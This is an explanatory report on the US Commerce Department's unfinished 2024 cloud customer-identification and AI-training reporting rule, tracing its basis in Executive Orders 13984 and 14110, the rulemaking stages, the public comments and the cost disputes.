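# What became of the US cloud customer identification rule after Executive Order 14110 was revoked

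## The 2024 proposal and how a US federal rule is made

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are, and to report to the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model on their machines. Commerce never made the rule final, so as of December 2026 it binds nobody. No final version or notice of withdrawal is known under RIN 0694-AJ35, the Regulation Identifier Number used to track this rulemaking in official lists and notices. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025.

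The proposal carried out two executive orders, which are written instructions from the President to federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, on foreign cyberattacks, on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place, so it matters which order each part of the proposal came from.

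### Renting a server, and why the government cared who did it

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is a cloud service in which a customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs software of its choice on it. For example, an online bicycle shop that needs a computer running day and night can rent one from a company such as Amazon Web Services instead of buying it. The shop installs whatever software it likes and pays for the hours it uses. Webmail is a different kind of cloud service because the provider chooses the program.

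The Department of Commerce's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), gives the full definition, which it took from the 2021 order. The customer usually controls the operating system and the applications but not the hardware underneath. The definition covers free trials, shares of a machine, and whole machines dedicated to one customer. Commerce wanted the definition to be broad and read it to include content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors) and proxy services (which pass on traffic for others). It did not cover companies that only register domain names, because they don't rent out computing.

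The Department of Commerce had explained the problem with rented servers more than two years earlier, in a notice with the same title, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). Foreign hackers open an account with a US provider, use it to steal data or target critical infrastructure, then destroy the evidence and move to another service. Investigators must then rely on the provider's customer records, which may contain very little. Resellers make investigations harder still, because a hacker can rent US computing from a foreign reseller that keeps no record of identities, and a US court order served on the original provider then reveals only the reseller's name.

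By 2024, Commerce was also worried about foreign hackers renting large amounts of computing power to train AI models that assist or automate attacks.

The remedy came from banking and similar industries, which have long had "know your customer" duties. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the press release that accompanied the proposal, made the comparison explicitly. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that issued the proposal and also runs US export controls. Respondents to Commerce's 2021 notice said that cloud providers collected no standard set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Commerce conceded in that notice that foreign hackers often have fake names and fake government documents ready, and some respondents thought that savvy attackers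 would get past any identity check.

### The four parts of the proposal

Commerce planned to add the new duties to Part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force, as sections 7.300 to 7.310. Four of those sections contain the main provisions.

**Customer identification (section 7.302).** Every US provider would have to keep a written customer identification program, with procedures for identifying its customers and verifying the foreign ones. Providers would have to collect at least the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to access the account. For a company, the provider would also have to identify the individuals who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. Americans would not go through verification, but in practice providers would have to ask all new customers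 some questions to find out which were foreign. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certify their programs to Commerce annually. This part of the proposal implements section 1 of Executive Order 13984.

**Foreign resellers (section 7.303).** A foreign reseller is a foreign business that resells a US provider's services. Commerce put the duty on the US provider, which could deal only with foreign resellers that ran an identification program to the same standard. The provider would have to hand over a reseller's written program within ten days if Commerce asked. If a reseller was failing to run its program, or making no honest effort to keep hackers out, the provider would have to act, and end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed the problem. The section did not cover US resellers because Commerce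 treated them as providers. The requirement came from section 4.2(d) of Executive Order 14110.

**Section 7.307 (special measures)** would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict foreign customers' access to US cloud services case by case. If the Secretary found that a foreign person had a pattern of using these services for cyberattacks, or of reselling them to people who did, the Secretary could forbid US providers to serve that person or set conditions on the account. The Secretary could do the same to customers throughout a foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of people there were obtaining or reselling US services for attacks. Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult other departments, including State, Treasury, Defense and Justice, and weigh the harm to US providers and legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce published an extension,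 and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. The legal basis for these measures is section 2 of Executive Order 13984.

Section 7.308 of the proposal would give a provider 15 days to report to Commerce any transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates of the training run, and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. Foreign resellers would report to the US provider, which would forward their reports to Commerce. The proposal did not specify how large a model had to be. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions later, in separate interpretive rules that it could update as the technology changed. The reporting requirement came from section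 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110, one of the AI clauses that lost effect when the order was revoked in 2025.

Two parts of the proposal come from each order, but the Department of Commerce cited only the 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, in its formal list of legal authorities. It also cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate certain foreign-linked dealings during a declared national emergency. The list omits Executive Order 14110, although the section on the rule's purpose mentions both orders. Formally, then, even the reseller and AI-training parts rested on IEEPA and the 2021 order.

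The penalties would also have come from IEEPA. A violation could bring a civil fine of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum for willful violations was a $1 million criminal fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

The number of companies the proposed rule would have affected is uncertain. Commerce counted about 25 US providers and judged that four large ones dominated the market, but it had no figures on how many resellers sold cloud services. It used the number of all telecommunications resellers in the country as an upper limit, which brought the total to 1,837. Its estimate of the annual cost was therefore also uncertain, ranging from about $270,000 to $171.7 million.

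### From executive order to final rule

A rule of this kind passes through up to seven stages, and Commerce's proposal got through five of them.

The proposal began with Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to write rules imposing duties on cloud companies. *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021) explained to the industry within two weeks of the signing that the order itself imposed no such duties and relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Commerce later read both this order and Executive Order 14110 as requiring it to propose regulations for public comment, so it ruled out doing nothing. Read literally, though, the orders required only a proposal, not a final rule, so Commerce had complied once it published the proposal.

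The Department of Commerce then published an **advance notice** of proposed rulemaking, an optional stage in which an agency that has no draft yet asks the public how to write one. The notice came out on 24 September 2021, eight months after the order, and the department took comments until 25 October. It asked 15 questions, many with sub-questions. For example, it asked whether providers could check foreigners without in effect checking everyone, and how European privacy law would affect the records they would have to keep. It also asked whether the rule should cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers, and what cloud companies could learn from the customer checks that banks already perform.

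Commerce received 21 comments, and some of them influenced the 2024 text. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it now thought unduly burdensome, and clarified that US providers' foreign subsidiaries were not covered. It also let each provider design a program to fit its size and risks, as long as the program met a common minimum.

Commerce then published nothing on the rule for 28 months. The team responsible became part of BIS in 2022, and the rulemaking's number changed from RIN 0605-AA61 on the advance notice to RIN 0694-AJ35 on the proposal. The public docket, DOC-2021-0007, stayed the same. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave its own instructions about resellers and AI training, and Commerce published a proposal covering both orders three months later.

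**White House review** came before that publication. Under Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, agencies must send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House budget agency. OIRA checks the rules against the President's priorities and collects objections from other departments. Commerce recorded its cloud proposal as significant. Outsiders can partly follow this stage because OIRA publishes a list of the rules under review, with each rule's RIN, stage and arrival date. A final version of the cloud rule would normally appear on that list before its text became public.

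The **proposed rule** appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 29 January 2024 and ran to 38 pages. A proposed rule contains the exact wording the agency is considering, its reasons and its estimate of the costs. It has no legal force, so providers did not have to comply with section 7.302. Even if the rule had been made final, Commerce expected to allow providers up to a year to comply.

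**Public comments** were open for three months, until 29 April 2024, compared with one month in 2021. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal rulemaking, generally requires an agency to consider comments and respond to the significant points when it issues the final rule. Some comments went well beyond the wording of the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, for example, asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 itself.

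After the comments, the agency revises the draft and sends it to OIRA for a **second OIRA review**. The agency then publishes the **final rule**, with the date it takes effect. The new sections do not enter the Code of Federal Regulations or bind anyone until then. Comments closed more than two and a half years ago, and Commerce has not published a final cloud rule.

Rulemaking can go much faster. President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, on foreign access to Americans' sensitive data, on 28 February 2024, a month after the cloud proposal came out. The final rule under that order, the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), was ready that December. This is only one case, from a different department, but it suggests that ten months can be enough to take a national security rule about data and foreign customers from order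 to final text.

An agency can formally withdraw a proposal it has abandoned. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms inside the federal government, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a 2024 proposal on hazardous waste on 8 May 2026 because it concluded that the proposal would complicate the existing rules. Agencies are often slow to do so. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* concerns a proposal that the Treasury's financial crimes bureau withdrew after six years. Commerce's silence since 2024 is therefore weak evidence of a decision either way.

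Agencies also have a faster route, the **interim final rule**, which takes effect immediately, while the agency is still collecting comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used it in November 2026 for a rule on remote access to advanced chips, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November and that the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. It is a separate export-control rule with its own number, RIN 0694-AK50, but it is easy to mistake for the final version of the 2024 proposal because both concern foreign customers and rented computing.

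## Executive Order 13984, the 2021 cybersecurity order that stayed in force

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, lists President Biden's first order under the next number. The Federal Register printed Trump's order on 25 January, five days after Biden took office, so nearly all the work it called for fell to the Biden administration.

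Biden kept the order. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) gave Commerce until the end of September 2023 to publish a proposed rule under it. BIS sent a draft to OIRA on 16 August 2023, and OIRA cleared it on 19 January 2024, exactly three years after Trump signed the order. The dates of the OIRA review come from *OMB Approves BIS Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM* (2024) and earlier posts on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules. The blog also noted in 2021 that Biden had not included the order among those he revoked through Executive Order 13992. That omission alone is weak evidence that he meant to keep it, because Executive Order 13992 revoked orders about federal regulation in general.

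The draft reached OIRA more than ten weeks before Biden signed the AI order, so Commerce had already written a cloud rule under the 2021 order alone. It presumably added the AI-training reports during the review. Its agenda entry from that autumn, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News, still described a rule to carry out only sections 1, 2 and 5 of the 2021 order. When Biden signed the AI order, he told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that it was a further step in the same cyber emergency, and he cited Trump's 2021 order as one of the earlier steps.

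### The order, section by section

*Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021) opens with the President's finding of the facts that justify using emergency powers. It describes the same problem with rented servers and foreign resellers that Commerce later set out in its 2021 notice. The President concluded that the United States "must ensure" that providers verify who opens an account and keep records of the transactions. The order does not mention artificial intelligence.

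In **Section 1**, Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account, and he set minimum contents for those rules. They had to specify the documents and procedures for verifying foreign customers, including those who sublease from another customer. Providers would have to keep each foreign customer's national identification number, along with the customer details that Commerce later listed in its proposal. Payment records could include a credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet, and access records had to include the date and time of each use. The rules also had to limit third parties' access to this information.

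Trump's order gave Commerce some discretion. Commerce had to consider the different types of account and avoid unduly burdening providers. The Secretary could also exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. A provider might qualify, for example, if it already followed security practices that deter abuse. This could become a large exception if Commerce used it generously. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed letting providers apply in writing. Some respondents to the 2021 advance notice had opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose.

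Section 2 covers special measures, which are case-by-case restrictions on particular foreign persons or places. Trump listed what the Secretary must weigh before using them. For a foreign jurisdiction, these factors include how far it is a source of cyberattacks and whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States (an agreement to help each other's investigators obtain evidence). For a foreign person who resells American cloud services, the Secretary must consider how much of the business is legitimate and whether a milder step would be enough.

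Respondents in 2021 warned that the threat of special measures could drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies, and some doubted that the measures would work. Commerce borrowed from the Treasury's sanctions procedures when it designed its own. Under section 2(e) of Trump's order, the Secretary cannot require providers to take special measures until 180 days after issuing final identity rules.

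In section 3, Trump asked the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the industry and recommend ways for providers to share information voluntarily with each other and with the government. They also had to consider in their report whether companies needed more protection from lawsuits for sharing information. Section 4 required Commerce to estimate the order's cost and include it in its annual budget requests.

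Section 5 defines the order's terms, some with odd results. A "United States person" includes anyone located in the United States, so a foreign hacker who rents a server while staying in Boston is not a foreign person under the order. A server counts as a US product if it is in the United States or if an American company owns it, even in Frankfurt. However, the order's duties fall only on US persons who offer cloud services. A "foreign jurisdiction" can be a region within a country, including one controlled by a group that no government recognizes. The Secretary could therefore restrict accounts from a breakaway territory without restricting the rest of the country.

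Section 6 amends the 2015 order that declared the cyber emergency so that the Treasury can send Congress the required reports on that emergency. In section 7, Trump authorized the Secretary of Commerce to issue rules and use all the President's powers under IEEPA as needed to carry out the order. The order sets no penalties, so Commerce took them from IEEPA.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
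|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commerce | Propose rules on identity checks | 18 July 2021 |
| 2 | Commerce | Propose rules on special measures | 18 July 2021 |
| 3(a) | Justice and Homeland Security | Consult the industry on sharing information | 19 May 2021 |
| 3(b) | Justice and Homeland Security | Send recommendations to the President | 16 September 2021 |
| 4 | Commerce | Request funding | Each annual budget |
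| 7(a) | Commerce | Issue rules (a power, not a duty) | None |

### Does "propose" mean Commerce has to finish?

In sections 1 and 2, Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to "propose for notice and comment" regulations within 180 days. Commerce sent an advance notice to OIRA 18 days after that deadline and published it in September 2021, but the notice did not meet the requirement because it contained only questions and no draft rule. Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024, two and a half years late. Publishing that proposal may have been all the order required of Commerce.

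The wording favors that reading. The 180-day deadline applies to the proposal, and the order sets no date for anything after it. Trump also used different words for later stages. Section 2(e) refers to "final regulations", and under section 7(a) the Secretary is "authorized" to issue rules. He may have used the weaker verb "propose" because an order to issue a particular final rule would have settled the matter before Commerce had read the public's comments.

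Commerce seems to have read the order the same way. In the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that section 1 "requires the Secretary to propose" regulations, while the order as a whole gives the department "authority to require" identity checks. On that reading, Commerce had to propose regulations but could decide whether to make the checks mandatory.

Biden's staff also tracked the task as a proposal. The item in their 2023 plan was to "Publish a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking", although the White House quoted beside it a broader promise from the national strategy to prioritize "adoption and enforcement" of security measures by cloud providers. The *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024), published that May, classed as completed any item from the first plan with a completion date of March 2024 or earlier. The cloud item fits that definition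 and appears by title only, with no new deadline. The White House added no item for a final cloud rule. It did include one for the final rule on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, due by September 2025, but Congress had required that rule by statute, which limits what the comparison shows.

The argument that Commerce must go beyond a proposed rule starts from the order's purpose. Trump wrote that the United States must ensure identity checks, and he repeated this in a letter to Congress that the White House (2021) released with the order. A proposed rule can't ensure those checks because it binds nobody. Section 2(e) also supports the argument, because if Commerce never issues final identity rules, the 180-day clock never starts and the Secretary can never use the special measures. In section 7(a), Trump also directed all agencies to take "all appropriate measures" within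 their authority to carry out the order. On this reading, Commerce still has work to do, although it has no deadline.

The first reading is stronger. Section 2(e) is written on the assumption that a final rule will come, but it only limits when special measures can begin. The word "appropriate" in section 7(a) gives Commerce considerable discretion. The purpose argument shows that Trump expected a final rule when he signed the order, but he did not require one.

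A narrower objection is that the 2024 proposal lacked some of the minimum contents set out in section 1, because Commerce dropped the national identification numbers Trump had asked for. Commerce could defend the omission by pointing to his instruction in the same section to avoid undue burdens. Even if the objection succeeded, the remedy would be a corrected proposal, not a final rule.

Section 7(e) of the order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company that lost data to a hacker on a rented server, for example, could not use the order to make Commerce finish the rule. In practice, the President decides whether to press Commerce. The order sets no end date on Commerce's power to issue rules, so Commerce can still issue them, provided the emergency behind the order continues.

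### The emergency behind the order

Executive Order 13984 can impose duties on private companies only because IEEPA gives the President the power to do so. That power requires an emergency involving an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

President Obama declared the cyber emergency on 1 April 2015 in Executive Order 13694. He used it for sanctions, letting the Treasury freeze US property belonging to people behind serious foreign cyberattacks. Trump's 2021 order relies on the same emergency to regulate the American companies whose servers the attackers rent. In IEEPA, Congress gave the President power to act in such an emergency, and the 2021 order delegates that power to the Secretary of Commerce for a cloud rule. Commerce therefore cannot issue the rule on this basis unless IEEPA, the 2015 emergency and the 2021 order all remain valid.

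Under the National Emergencies Act, the cyber emergency ends automatically each year on its anniversary, 1 April, unless the President publishes a renewal notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress during the 90 days before. Trump explained this procedure in a message to Congress, the White House's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026).

Trump has renewed the national emergency twice since returning to office. He signed the first notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), on 27 March 2025, and the Federal Register published it on 31 March, one day before the anniversary. The second, a 2026 White House notice with the same title, is dated 24 March 2026 and extends the emergency for another year beyond 1 April 2026. The next renewal period opens on 1 January 2027.

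Both notices list the executive orders that presidents have issued under the emergency, including the 2021 order and the AI order, but mark only the AI order as revoked. Two months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump was still citing his own cloud order as a step against a continuing threat. This is good evidence that he had not withdrawn it by accident or implication.

Little more can be inferred from the list. In the corresponding passage of the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), Biden named only Executive Order 13757, a follow-up order from December 2016, even though Commerce was then taking comments on a rule under the 2021 order. An order can evidently remain in force without appearing in the notice, and its inclusion does not mean that the President plans to use it.

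If the President let the emergency lapse, the text of the 2021 order would remain, but Commerce could no longer use IEEPA powers under it and so could not finalize the 2024 proposal on its present legal basis. If a final rule were already in force, providers would generally no longer have to comply with it after the lapse, though the government could still pursue earlier violations. Commerce could revive the rule only if the President declared a new emergency or another statute gave it the authority.

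### What Executive Orders 14144 and 14306 changed

Two later orders amended the rules based on the cyber emergency. Biden signed Executive Order 14144, on federal cybersecurity, on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. Section 9 rewrote the criteria for sanctions under the 2015 order. He justified the change to Congress in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025) by citing growing threats from ransomware, break-ins to critical infrastructure and sanctions evasion. The revised criteria cover, among others, people who carry out ransomware attacks on Americans or US allies, and the leaders of groups already under sanctions.

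This affected whose property the Treasury could freeze, not which customers a cloud company would have to identify. Biden cited the 2021 order as part of the emergency's history but did not change its text.

On 6 June 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025). Section 3 changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in two parts of the 2015 order's sanctions criteria, so the Treasury could no longer use those parts against Americans. Trump cited the 2021 order, as Biden had, but did not amend it. It needed no such change because its identity checks and special measures already concerned foreign persons.

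Trump did cut much of Biden's January 2025 order, including instructions for new contract terms that would require companies selling software to the government to submit proof of secure development practices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), earlier administrations had tried to consolidate responsibility for cybersecurity at the federal level, whereas Trump's June order moved responsibilities to industry or dropped them.

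This revision left the 2021 order in force, but that does not show that Trump wanted Commerce to finish the cloud rule. In the policy statement of Executive Order 14144, Biden had called better accountability for software and cloud providers especially critical. Trump replaced the whole statement, and his version does not mention cloud providers.

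## The 2024 comments and the nine months without a final rule

Comments on the cloud proposal closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce had not finished the rule when President Biden left office nearly nine months later, on 20 January 2025, and the department is not known to have given a reason. Judging from the comments and from what BIS published instead, the bureau most likely put other rules first while this one still needed a lot of redrafting.

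Commerce received 522 comments, compared with 21 in 2021, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a note the law firm Akin published the day comments closed. Akin still expected a final rule but did not know whether Commerce would narrow the requirements.

### The advisory committee's finding of 2023

Several of the critics relied on a report that the White House itself had requested. In December 2022, the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the President, to study how foreign hackers abuse American internet infrastructure. The committee unanimously approved its report in September 2023 (Edwards, 2024, *White House Advisory Committee Recommends Ways to Combat Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure*).

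NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that making cloud providers verify foreign customers, as the 2021 order proposed, was unlikely to reduce abuse and could cause friction with allies whose help the United States needs against cyberattacks. Neither the companies nor the agencies that briefed the committee had a reliable way to tell foreign customers from domestic ones during routine online sales. Hackers already disguise their activity as American, and the committee thought extra checks on foreigners would give them more reason to do so.

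People who know the industry made this judgment with little data. NSTAC admitted that nobody had documented how common the abuse was, and that it had seen no rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. Government officials could not tell the committee which kinds of abuse worried them most.

The committee was also not neutral. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom chaired the study group, according to the summary of a May 2023 meeting (NSTAC, 2023), and Amazon would have had to comply with the rule. The White House had asked for proposals that kept action voluntary and led by the private sector, so the group had little reason to favor mandatory checks.

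The finding also concerned the order's version of the checks, which included the national identification numbers that Commerce later dropped. That change addresses some of the privacy concerns but not the problem of hackers who lie about who they are.

Commerce published its proposal four months after the vote, so the finding alone can't explain why the rule stalled later. But the finding gave opponents a source with official standing, and they quoted it often.

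### What the commenters argued

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, argued that an identity check only works if hackers tell the truth about who they are. State-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia take over legitimate accounts, so they appear to be American. He also rejected the comparison with banks, which have international agreements and common standards for checking identity. Foreign cloud companies generally don't check customers' identities, so American providers would have a cost that their competitors don't. European governments that already distrust American access to data would have another reason to shut US providers out.

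Voci preferred to build on an exemption in the proposal. A provider could skip the customer identification program if it ran an approved "abuse deterrence program", which looks for warning signs of hacking and responds to them. If Commerce insisted on identity checks, he wanted it to limit them to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt customers from allied countries.

The best reply is that the Department of Commerce (2024) wanted the checks both to deter attackers and to give investigators records they could request after an attack. Even a record with a false name can help an investigator if the same payment card or internet address turns up on several accounts. False identities are also a problem for Voci's fallback, because a hacker who can pose as an American can also pose as a Canadian.

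The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), or i2Coalition, a trade group of hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, focused on how the rule would affect Americans, whom it supposedly didn't cover. The coalition concluded that providers would have to collect identity data from everybody, perhaps even from someone opening a blog, because they can't verify foreign customers without knowing who is foreign, and anyone can claim to be American.

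The proposal's wording supports much of this. Providers would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person, and on the owners of any company that did. The Department of Commerce would have let each provider base its procedures on risk, but it named no procedure that would always be enough. The coalition read the proposal as allowing a civil fine of up to $250,000 per violation, so it expected careful companies to collect too much information and small ones to operate under constant legal uncertainty.

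The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for safe harbors, meaning specified steps that would guarantee compliance. It wanted to exempt services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. Under its proposal, providers of other services could treat a customer as American based on a US internet address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement.

Commerce could answer that it asked only for a "reasonable belief" about identity, not certainty. The suggested safe harbors would also have left very little of the rule, since a hacker can easily rent an American internet address. Commerce had to choose between checking many Americans and leaving an easy way around the checks. A narrower safe harbor, such as one for services with little computing power, would have made that choice easier, but Commerce would still have had to make it.

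In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, wrote that foreign customers could easily evade the rule if providers accepted their word that they were American. ITIF shared Commerce's goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but thought the rule would fail to achieve it. It pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years. A check on new customers might not have affected such a group.

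ITIF also complained that the government had published little about how hackers use rented servers, although the cyber emergency was almost a decade old. It wanted Commerce to give broad exemptions to providers with good security and to put extra duties on those that tolerate abuse. It asked Commerce, if it went ahead anyway, to decide beforehand how it would measure success and to review the results.

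A rule that fails against Volt Typhoon, a patient state group, could still hinder less careful hackers. *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes hackers who open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. They need a steady supply of new accounts, so a slower and more intrusive sign-up would make their work somewhat harder. But IST also describes a robust criminal market in stolen account credentials, which supports ITIF's view.

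ITIF's demand for evidence is harder to answer. The Department of Commerce conceded that it could not be certain how many attacks involved rented servers and that it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits.

In its comment, IST (2024) doubted the identity checks but saw promise in the exemption for abuse deterrence programs. It asked Commerce to specify what a program must contain at minimum, give providers time to build one, and follow a fair procedure before revoking an exemption.

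Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised Commerce to go ahead with customer identification but delay the AI-training reporting requirement until allies had matching rules. They accepted that identity checks would not stop every hacker and that some would move to foreign clouds, but considered the checks an important first step that could deter some attackers and help providers identify others.

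Feldgoise and Dohmen were much more critical of the AI provisions. They said Commerce had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of AI models more than their use, although the harm depends largely on the use. Hackers don't need to train a model, because free ones are available, and criminals had recently used Meta's Llama 2. They read the definition as covering most of the latest language models, since most could write code. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies to stay below a threshold at each one.

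CSET favored waiting on the AI-training reports because sending them to Washington could alienate allies worried about trade secrets and push foreign developers toward foreign clouds. One objection is that waiting would let other governments decide when, or whether, an American rule took effect. The same reasoning applies to customer identification, since hackers can also avoid it by using foreign clouds. CSET's different treatment of the two parts makes sense mainly because AI-training reports would go to the government automatically, whereas most customer records would stay with the provider until investigators asked for them.

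At least one group, the Center for AI Policy, wanted a tougher rule. Its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) warned that Commerce would mostly be checking paperwork, and that a provider could have an excellent written program and never follow it. The center proposed that each provider send Commerce a small random sample of cases every year to show how it had handled real customers. It also wanted reports on foreign purchases of computing that could make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

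The annual sample is a sensible answer to a real weakness, and it would have cost much less than inspecting every provider. But it would also have sent some customers' details to the government without any investigation, which was the privacy critics' concern. The weapons reports would have made the disputed AI section even broader.

These groups disagreed about identity checks, but several of them wanted Commerce to deal with AI separately. The Chamber asked for this, and so did several industry associations, including the software trade group SIIA, in a joint letter (SIIA, 2024). Following CSET's advice would also have separated the two. Commerce could have done this, because the two executive orders required only proposals and Commerce had already published one. Trouble with the AI section therefore doesn't explain why the customer identification section also stalled.

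### What the rule would have cost

Commerce calculated the cost by multiplying the number of firms by estimates of staff time and wages. The i2Coalition disputed nearly every figure.

| | Department of Commerce | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 25 to 1,837 | Possibly more than 17,000 |
| Setting up a program, per firm | 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440 | At least a year of engineering and upwards of $1 million at smaller firms |
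| Checking one customer | 20 minutes, or $39 | $500 to $4,500 at banks |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 to 1,000 | Many times more, with no exact figure |

Commerce's low estimate is hard to believe. It is based on 20 firms each checking 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 accounts for the whole American cloud industry, while the high estimate is based on about 1.8 million. Checking customers and updating the written programs made up roughly 84 percent of the high estimate's $171.7 million total, so an error in the number of firms or accounts would greatly affect that total.

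The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's figures have problems too. It took the 17,000 firms from a census category that also includes data processing companies, some of which may not rent out servers. Commerce's count of telecommunications resellers has the same weakness. The $1 million came from one unnamed member. The bank figures came from a survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. The banks surveyed spent 31 to 210 days on a single review, and a cloud company would be very unlikely to spend that long on a customer renting a cheap server. The coalition itself argued elsewhere in its comment that nobody had shown banking to be a useful comparison.

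Commerce probably underestimated the cost of the rule. Its estimate for setting up a program covered only a manager's time and left out the engineers and outside vendors a company would need to add identity checks to its sign-up page. If 17,000 firms each checked 1,000 accounts at Commerce's figure of $39 per check, the checks alone would cost about $660 million a year.

The Department of Commerce also estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes on average to file an AI-training report. Commenters doubted that providers could write these reports at all. The coalition said providers cannot see what customers run on their servers, and the Chamber made a similar point about customers' training and security practices. Voci suggested basing the reports on things a provider can see, such as the use of 10^26 computing operations on export-controlled chips within three months. He also asked how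 Commerce would reconcile the reports with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customer records.

Commerce seems to have done this analysis in a hurry. It estimated the government's own cost at $409,200, but its assumptions (500 notifications, each reviewed by two employees for ten hours apiece at $102.30 an hour) multiply to just over $1 million.

### Why Commerce did not finish

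The comments are the best-documented explanation for the lack of a final rule. Commerce had to review about 25 times as many as in 2021, and some raised legal problems that a court might have taken seriously. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that IEEPA covers transactions with a foreign interest, so Commerce could not use it to make an American company check an American customer. It also argued that Commerce could not set the size threshold for AI models without another round of public comment, because the threshold would determine who had to report.

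These documents show the objections Commerce faced, but they don't show that those objections kept it from issuing a final rule. Commerce had heard many of the same complaints in 2021, and NSTAC's in 2023, and had published the proposal anyway. Critics had also offered several ways to narrow the rule, and Commerce does not appear to have taken up any of them.

There is also documentary evidence that the rule was hard to draft. Commerce had left the technical definition of a large AI model for later. It could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that information as confidential. The proposal came 28 months after the advance notice, which suggests that the work was slow even before the AI provisions complicated it. At that pace, nine months would not have been enough to produce a final rule.

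The lack of a threshold for AI models was probably not the main obstacle to a final rule, because BIS had a figure it was willing to use. In September 2024 it proposed another rule, under which American companies would report their own training runs above 10^26 operations, the number Voci had suggested in April. It would have been harder to decide how a provider could know what a customer was training, and what the provider had to do to establish that a customer was American.

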